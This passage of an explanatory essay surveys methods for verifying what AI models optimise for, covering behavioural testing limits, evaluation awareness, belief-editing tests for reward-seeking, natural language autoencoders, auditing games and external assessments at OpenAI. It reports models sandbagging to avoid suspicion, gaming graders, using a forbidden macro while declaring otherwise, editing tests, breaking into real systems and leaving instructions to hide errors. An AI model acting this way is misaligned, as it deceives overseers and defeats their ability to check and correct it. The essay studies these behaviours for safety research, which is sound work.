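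(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but we can't conclude that from the tests. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses would take about 30 million clean tests.

Real tests usually provide less evidence than this. If the 3,000 tests are 100 rewordings each of 30 scenarios, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the testers have closer to 30 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 10%. If the judge who scores the transcripts also notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 20%.

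Testers can improve on random sampling by searching for inputs likely to cause failures, as automated audits do. If a search makes a failure 100 times as common as in ordinary use, each test without that failure provides about as much evidence as 100 such tests on ordinary inputs. But nobody knows this factor for a failure that has never appeared. If the failure depends on a cue that the testers didn't think of, their search may trigger it less often than ordinary use does.

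The calculation also requires the tests to resemble how the model will be used. Three thousand chats without misbehaviour don't put a limit on how often a model will misbehave when it runs a company's software.

### Tests that the model recognises

Even tests that cover the right subjects can differ from real use in one respect, which is that the model may recognise them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects 90% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of

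0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real uses, its rate across all real uses is about 4.8%. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.59% estimate more precise but no closer to 4.8%. Real models can show this kind of gap, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives hand-picked examples of models that worked out what a test was for. The researchers stated in the prompt what a grader preferred and what people preferred, to see which the model would follow. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another decided that the grader's preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. Judged only by their final choices, both models would have looked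 loyal to people.

Reading the chain of thought catches some of this. In tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints (saved copies) from o3's training reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but directed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. So in some transcripts they must have directed their action at the grader without mentioning it in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

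Models also make the opposite mistake, as Mythos 5 did when it took real computer systems for a simulation. A developer therefore needs to know how a model behaves when it thinks it is in a simulation and when it thinks someone is grading it. If a model doesn't write down these beliefs, researchers can look for signs of them in its activations.

### Situations that nobody can safely try

Developers can't safely test how an AI would behave in some real situations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could successfully go rogue in it. For example, an AI might have enough access to copy itself somewhere its developers could not reach. Testing directly whether it would refuse such an opportunity requires giving it a real one, and if it accepts, the damage is real. A simulated opportunity is safe because the AI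 can't succeed, but the AI might notice this difference.

Carlsmith calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test an AI on safe inputs and get good behaviour on dangerous ones without a failed attempt to learn from. He proposes that they first make sure the AI follows instructions on safe inputs and isn't faking this to influence their conclusions. They then study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of safe input to another, until they can predict and control what it will do on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. Finally, they have to give it instructions that rule out going rogue. He thinks getting the instructions right may be comparatively easy and the rest very hard.

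Carlsmith still expects a great deal from behavioural research, because developers can run far more experiments on an AI than psychologists can on people, and other AIs can do much of the work. He also mentions that engineers have sometimes got complicated things right at the first serious attempt, as with the Moon landing. But an AI, unlike a lunar module, might recognise a test and fake its behaviour, so developers have to rule out faking before they can treat test results as evidence of how it will generalise.

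His target is also narrower than matching the AI's goals to human goals. An AI could care about quite different things from its developers and still reliably refuse to go rogue. But developers would need to know that its refusal did not depend on the chance of getting caught.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues use a method called Contrastive SDF to test for one such dependence, reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Moving the coin in CoinRun separated two goals by changing the game, whereas Contrastive SDF changes what the model believes about its grader, so that pleasing the grader and doing what people want require different actions.

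The experiment starts with a choice between two equally good programming styles. In Python, for instance, a program can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The researchers generate about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards comprehensions. They generate a matching set in which users prefer loops. They train one copy of the model on both sets and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents describes how an AI responds to these preferences, because the model might simply imitate that response.

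Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks, with no preference mentioned in the prompt. The measure is

gap = (comprehension rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops) − (comprehension rate when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions).

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 40 percentage points, which suggests that the model leans towards the grader. A model that follows users might use them in 25% and 80% of programs, a gap of −55 points. A model that ignores both would use them equally often in each case, so the gap would be zero.

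For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate *R* to log-odds, log[*R*/(1 − *R*)], before subtracting, because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move. A rise from 46% to 54% is a change of 0.32 in log-odds, but a rise from 90% to 98% is a change of 1.7.

An earlier version of the method described only one party's preferences, and it failed. In one case, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Giving the two parties opposite preferences blocks this kind of inference.

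To test whether the method could recover a known loyalty, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the loyalty each version was trained to have. The version trained to please the grader, for example, had a gap of 81 points between the grader and users. On three other sets of tasks, the method again recovered the loyalties to the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

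The researchers think they trained this version less successfully. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training did shift the gap towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but a flaw in the method could produce the same pattern.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models for a more independent check. Both had learned through RL to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues distinguish such reward hacking from reward-seeking, because a model could learn a habit like skipping difficult tests without considering what the grader will reward. Even so, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward hacker, and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The smaller gap in Kimi agreed with Redwood's impression that it had learned to reward hack less strongly. The documents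 never mentioned the models' exploits, so training had apparently taught the models something broader than how to carry them out.

The researchers then examined four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run for o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each, covering three programming styles, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later model was not just responding more strongly to any document it had trained on. The grader's advantage clearly rose in two of the four main sets of tasks, while results in the other two were mixed.

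In a version about honesty, the model has to promise its supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

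A tester who saw only the late copy that believed its grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. Comparison with the other copy shows that this record reveals little about the model's attitude to promises. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The researchers obtained these results about a model's aims by observing its behaviour. But they had to fine-tune copies of the model, so outsiders who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't run the same test. The evidence for the rise comes from one RL run and mostly from short tasks. It concerns checkpoints without safety training rather than the o3 that OpenAI released.

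A small gap would be hard to interpret, because the model might not be a reward-seeker or might not have applied the new belief to its work, as happened in some of the more complex tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. They also warn that more capable models may notice that somebody has altered their beliefs.

The method can only test specific hypotheses. The researchers compared the grader with three named parties, and a model might follow something they left out. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on AIs that care specifically about reward would miss similar motives that are at least about as plausible. Even a large gap doesn't show why the model follows its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may want approval to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue something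 else later. Both motives produce the same gap as long as the grader has power over the model.

### Claims that verification is impossible

Some arguments go further and conclude that no method can verify a model's alignment. One relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in the 1950s. For any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no single procedure can correctly decide whether every possible program has it. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever send a certain harmful message. For any program *P* that doesn't send the message, we could write a new program that runs *P* and sends the message if *P* finishes. Checking the new program would then reveal whether *P* ever finishes, but Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

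But developers do not need to verify all programs. Programmers routinely prove things about particular programs, often by writing them in a restricted form that makes proofs possible. Developers could likewise build AI systems within a class they know how to verify. Brown and colleagues' robots belong to such a class. Two questions are enough to verify them only because they choose rationally and have known features.

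A language model whose input and output have a maximum length is also decidable in principle, because somebody could try every input, so the theorem does not rule out verifying it. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test.

The idea of a verifiable class therefore answers the logical objection but does not offer a practical method. Nobody has shown that a system as capable as today's language models can belong to such a class. A proof would also need an exact definition of the harm to exclude. And the idea doesn't help with models that developers have already built in the usual way.

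The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues from the problem of induction that, for any aligned rule that fits a model's behaviour so far, infinitely many misaligned rules fit it equally well. For example, a model might have learned to behave well until a certain date and badly afterwards. He applies the same argument to evidence from inside the network, and concludes that misalignment is far more probable than alignment, however much evidence anyone collects.

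Arvan's premise is correct, and reward C is a small example of it. His conclusion about probability doesn't follow, because the number of possible rules doesn't determine how likely each one is. Infinitely many laws of physics fit every observation so far and imply that all bridges will collapse tomorrow, but engineers reasonably ignore them because each contains an arbitrary, unexplained date. Nothing in a model's training would normally single out a particular day either. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity doesn't support Arvan's conclusion, because their sensible and reversed accounts predict the same behaviour, whereas his rules predict different behaviour and take longer to state.

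Some conditions are much less arbitrary than a date. "Behave well while somebody is grading" is a short rule for a model that already has a concept of graders, and RL can reward it. The late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on such a condition, and Dubiński and colleagues' models learned other conditions from their training data. Testers can reasonably ignore most of Arvan's infinitely many rules, but they still have to think of the few plausible ones.

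### A model that behaves well everywhere

A defender of behavioural testing can also argue that if a model would act well in every situation it could reach, there is nothing further to verify. On this view, if rewards A and B send the robot to the office by the same route in every building, there is no reason to prefer one to the other. Skalse and colleagues' criterion supports this argument, because it counts ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same outcome. Brown and colleagues' definition of alignment also depends on the robot's policy and not on the reward function behind it.

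This reply settles what verification means for anyone who defines goals by behaviour, but it leaves open how anyone could know that its condition holds. "Every situation it could reach" includes situations that nobody has tested, situations where the model correctly believes that nobody is watching, and Carlsmith's dangerous inputs. A developer who wants to predict behaviour in those situations from behaviour elsewhere has to assume something about how the model generalises. A hypothesis about what the model optimises for is one of the few things that could support such a prediction, so developers still have a practical reason to ask what its goal is.

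The reply also depends on people being able to recognise good behaviour, which gets harder when a model produces work they can't easily check. And it depends on the model and its surroundings staying the same, but developers train models further, give them new tools and connect them to new systems, and each change can put a model in situations it couldn't reach before. The robots with rewards A and C are equally good couriers while the storeroom is locked, but anyone deciding whether to unlock it needs to know which reward their robot has.

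## Whether looking inside can show what a model optimises for

The robot's owner could try to read its reward function directly before deciding whether to unlock the storeroom. Researchers who look inside language models hope to do something similar, but what they should look for depends on whether the model contains an objective.

Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, searches for weights with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that it might settle on a network that runs a search of its own, comparing possible actions by an objective that nobody chose. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, uses "inner alignment" for the problem of making this learned objective match the one used in training. In CoinRun, an inner objective would be something in the network that represents distance to the right, together with a process that ranks moves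 by it.

Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative" and considered three cases. If inner optimisers hardly ever arise, there is no inner objective to align. If they arise by default but developers can prevent them, it may be better to do so, because a system that isn't an optimiser might not push its objective to a harmful extreme. If they are likely and hard to prevent, developers can be confident in a very capable system only if they align its inner objective as well as the training objective.

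A model whose behaviour comes from many separate habits, or from different characters in different contexts, may have no single inner objective, so a search for one could find nothing. The model could still do harm, as the models trained on insecure code did.

Finding a relevant concept inside a model is much easier than showing that it is the model's objective. Suppose researchers find the concept of reward active in a model while it answers a question. The model may only be processing a text about rewards, or it may be choosing its answer to get one. The researchers can separate these explanations by changing the concept and checking whether the answer changes. But to call reward the model's objective, they would also need to show that it guides choices in many situations, including those where the prompt doesn't mention it. To meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, they would have to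 find the internal search too.

### Turning activations into words

In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool that provides some of the most direct evidence about what current models represent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English, as reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, whereas sparse autoencoders break activations into features that someone has to label afterwards.

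A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. The first, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. Researchers take the activations *h* at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model, and insert them where the verbaliser would normally receive the numbers for a word. The verbaliser then writes a few short passages. The second part, the reconstructor, is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that *h* came from. It reads the passages, without seeing *h*, and produces its own estimate *ĥ*. Training both parts reduces

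average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training, with *h* as the target. The verbaliser learns by RL. It writes several explanations of the same activations, and training makes the ones that lead to a more accurate *ĥ* more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report accuracy as

1 − (average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between 20% and 40% of the variation was missing from the reconstructions. A rarely active goal might account for very little of the variation, in which case training would give the verbaliser little reason to mention it.

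The loss doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. Early runs that started from plain copies of the model sometimes produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far during RL. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the summaries help keep the verbaliser from inventing a code that only the reconstructor can read.

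Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### A planned rhyme and an expected reward

An NLA can also be used to change a model's activations, which gives a way to test an explanation. The researchers edit the text, run the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and call the difference between the two results Δ. They then replace the model's activations with

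*h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. If the explanation described something the model uses, its behaviour should change in the way the edit predicts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about somebody who grabs a carrot. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanations already mentioned a rabbit at the line break before it. The researchers edited the explanations, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". When they applied this edit strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy.

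This is good evidence that the model represents how its sentence will end and uses that representation to reach that ending. However, adding a direction associated with mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, even if the model had not planned anything.

A second experiment avoids this problem. It uses a test introduced by Nitishinskaya and Schoen, in which the user asks for an odd number but a line of code in the prompt indicates that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd number. The explanations referred to the reward for even numbers and to a possible alignment test. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation for a single token at the end of the line of code. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same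 kind did, even though the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number.

So information about reward can influence what a current model does without appearing in its answer. But the effect depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service. The prompt also supplied the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the model pursues reward when nobody mentions it. The two experiments show plans and expectations that affect behaviour, but neither revealed a process that scores many possible actions against a stored objective. An inner optimiser would need such plans and expectations, but a model without one could have them too.

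### Searching for a planted motive

Testing whether a tool can uncover a hidden objective requires a model whose objective the researchers already know. In March 2025, an Anthropic team led by Samuel Marks described an "auditing game" in which four human teams tried to discover what such a model had been trained to pursue. Three succeeded. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a copy of the model that other researchers can use (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

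The original is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then used supervised fine-tuning and RL to teach the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Its planted motive is to do whatever it believes a reward model will score highly. An auditor wins by identifying this motive, which connects the model's odd habits, and not just by noticing one of them, such as favouring chocolate in recipes.

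Early successes depended heavily on the training data. Another Anthropic team replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which could repeat the game as often as necessary. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data didn't include the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for text that revealed the model's motive. Such a search would help much less with a motive that arose during RL, because there might be no document describing it.

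Anthropic researchers trained their own natural language autoencoder (NLA) and sparse autoencoder on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the NLA, but without access to the model's training data, found the model's motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the NLA found it less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA explanations that connected this with known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that linked them.

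This is real progress on a hard version of the game, although the NLA had some access to the evidence. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. This advantage is fair, because an auditor of a commercial model could start from the same kind of copy. The researchers also revised their grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued. They then froze the revised rules and applied them to every attempt.

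To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases. That is still a finding about what the model knows. Inferring what it pursues from this finding is easy in this game because the developers had trained the model to act on that knowledge. Nobody would know whether a commercial model had been trained this way.

The numbers also show how little an unsuccessful audit proves. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that a hidden motive is as likely as not, never reports one that isn't there, and has a 15% chance of finding a real one. After one failed attempt, the probability that the model has a hidden motive is

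0.85 / (0.85 + 1) ≈ 46%,

down from 50%. If 20 failed attempts were independent, the probability would fall below 4%. But attempts with the same tool can miss the same thing for the same reason. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a later layer of the planted model, it mentioned particular habits but never the reward model. Twenty attempts with that NLA would have had the same blind spot.

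Agents that could search only the pre-training documents did better than agents that could also search the fine-tuning data. The agents with both tended to assume that misalignment came from fine-tuning and looked there first, while those with only the pre-training documents found the invented paper almost at once. In that setting, adding the NLA gave no benefit.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

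One model with a planted behaviour can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from example chats and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods.

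An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard. The table gives some of the success rates. A "helper" is another model that writes many prompts, runs them and returns the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
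| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. The five tools that use activations, including sparse autoencoders and models that answer questions about activations, helped with only some target models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training.

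Text continuation may have succeeded partly because of how the models were trained. It worked more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, which may reproduce something like those documents when asked to continue raw text. On the hardest models, which were trained on chats and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. It is unclear which of these groups is most like a commercial model with a motive that nobody planted. All of the models were also narrowly fine-tuned, which can leave unusually obvious traces in activations.

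The internal tools gave the agent useful leads. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But with each of two of the tools that needed no activations, it succeeded in 15.

With other models, the agent had the right clue but failed to interpret it. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code, the autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty was counterproductive because they often confessed to faults they did not have.

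AuditBench mostly tests whether an auditor can describe a behaviour, which is easier than finding an objective. A model that always flatters its users might be optimising for their approval or might just have a habit, and the auditor succeeds by reporting the flattery in either case. Sheshadri and colleagues' results are therefore a strong reason to try easy-to-run behavioural tools first, but they don't establish which tools are best at finding an objective. They also predate NLAs.

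### When an explanation is wrong

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the concern that an autoencoder's text may contain enough clues to reconstruct an activation without describing what the activation represents. In an independent version of the method by a researcher named Chalnev, which the paper cites, the explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

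Some errors are easy to check. Explanations of the couplet referred to lines that were not in the prompt, and explanations of a text about Korean history named sources that were not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

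These checks work because people can compare the explanation with the text the model was processing, but they can't do this for a claim about the model's intentions. Recurring claims about intentions may deserve more trust than isolated ones, but the researchers tested this rule only on claims about the text.

Another objection is that the verbaliser might only be rewriting the text near the token. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three models with different secrets received identical text. An NLA trained on the original model, before it had any secret, gave a different answer for each. Since the text was the same, the differences had to come from the activations.

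*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found information that a model did not report when asked. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays in English, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the text itself. However, the verbaliser may have inferred some of this information itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses cases in which explanations drew on the verbaliser's own processing rather than that of the model under study.

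A model may also be unable to put some of what it represents into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other tools might detect even if it never appeared in a verbaliser's explanations. NLAs also take a lot of computation. Each explanation takes up to about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to explain, and long agent transcripts are among the hardest to cover.

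### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In the blackmail test, the model read about the engineer's affair and declined to threaten him. Some transcripts showed no sign that the model suspected a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the explanation is right, the refusal is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real engineer.

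To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had another AI check the explanation of each one for signs of test awareness. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 explanations did. Under this rule, a checker that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, so the researchers needed transcripts from real use for comparison.

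In 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested, although it never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The checker flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and both were about designing evaluations.

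Nobody can directly observe whether the model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should have changed. When they steered the model's activations towards test awareness, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they steered away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure either fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

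This measure is better evidence than a few striking quotations, but it is suited to comparisons rather than exact rates. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because 50 tokens from a long response often missed the relevant passage. A figure of 26% therefore doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 26% of the time.

NLAs also helped with questions about motive. In one example, researchers had Opus 4.6 calculate an answer with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deliberate concealment. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the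 discrepancy rather than planned to mislead anyone. Another method, which traces how features affect an output, supported this account.

In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview worked on a task that prohibited macros, which are small stored programs. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. Its written output gave no reason, but explanations of its internal activity referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. These explanations fit what the model did, so deception is a plausible interpretation. But one transcript doesn't show whether the model generally tries to please or fool graders, or learned a trick for this type of task.

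Developers have also used NLAs to find faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned that language long before the model started using it, as if the model had decided the user was not really an English speaker. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found examples that fit without needing to know the model's objective.

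### Misaligned goals or misconfigured tests

After Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's misconfigured security tests, people disputed whether the models had meant to do harm. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate quoted by Mowshowitz, listed the letter among Anthropic's failings and said the company had later walked it back. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that this and two other matters could have been handled better.

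The two explanations differ over what the model would have done if it had correctly understood its situation. If it would have stopped on learning that the systems were real, it had a false belief, but if it would have carried on, correcting the configuration would not remove the underlying problem. The model's actions fit both explanations, for much the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann could not separate an agent's goals from the way it pursues them.

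In such a case, researchers could look inside the model for signs that it represented the systems as real or simulated just before it acted. They could then steer that representation towards "real" and see whether the model stopped. The timing matters, as in the rigged calculator example, because a concept that appears only after a decision probably did not cause it.

But the belief may depend on what the model is trying to do. A model that strongly favours finishing its task may accept weak reasons to think that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 perhaps did, just as a person with a deadline may accept weak reasons to skip a safety check. The misconfiguration would then explain why the opportunity existed, and the model's priorities would help explain why it ignored the warnings. Finding "this is a simulation" in its activations would therefore not rule out a problem with its priorities. The letter's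 two explanations were too simple a choice, although the incidents don't establish that the models had a harmful objective.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Developers have so far done much of this work on their own models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, called for more outside access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that testing only the final version of a model misses risks that arise earlier, while the developer is training the model or using it internally. The problem is worse when models can recognise that they are being tested.

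On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of assessments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment and controls, or those of later models. In the wording that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims:

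- training did not encourage subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will be able to see results from RL runs, including available reasoning and rewards, and prompt copies of the model saved during training. This access is relevant to what a model optimises for because Apollo could check what training rewarded and how behaviour changed as a result. The article also says OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, had begun leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors from users.

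Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use the company's tools for studying model internals to monitor training runs, find faults and help with alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models better, but if OpenAI trains against what Goodfire's tools detect, they will no longer provide an independent check. METR, which measures AI capabilities and risks, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run. Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

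Critics say the access falls well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

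The terms protect Apollo's independence in some ways. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how its limited access affected its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

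EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, covers the pilot's terms but no findings. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive conclusion. Counting from the day of the announcement, the four-month pilot would end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest.

If Apollo finds subversion, its evidence may be convincing even with limited access. The value of a report of no subversion will depend on how often Apollo's methods detect subversion when it is present. Apollo could estimate this by testing the same methods on copies of a model with a planted tendency to subvert its controls, although a planted tendency may be easier to find than one that arose during training.

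## How interventions guided by internals compare with fine-tuning

Tools that read a model's activations can guide its training and audit the trained model, and Goodfire will use them for both at OpenAI. These tools take effort to build, so a developer needs to know when they fix a problem better than fine-tuning on well-chosen data does, and what else they change in the model. The studies that compare the two approaches on the same problem mostly use models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

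### Steering around a trait

Researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), finding one takes only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure uses the description to collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and calculates

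*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Adding α*v* to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait if α is positive and suppresses it if α is negative.

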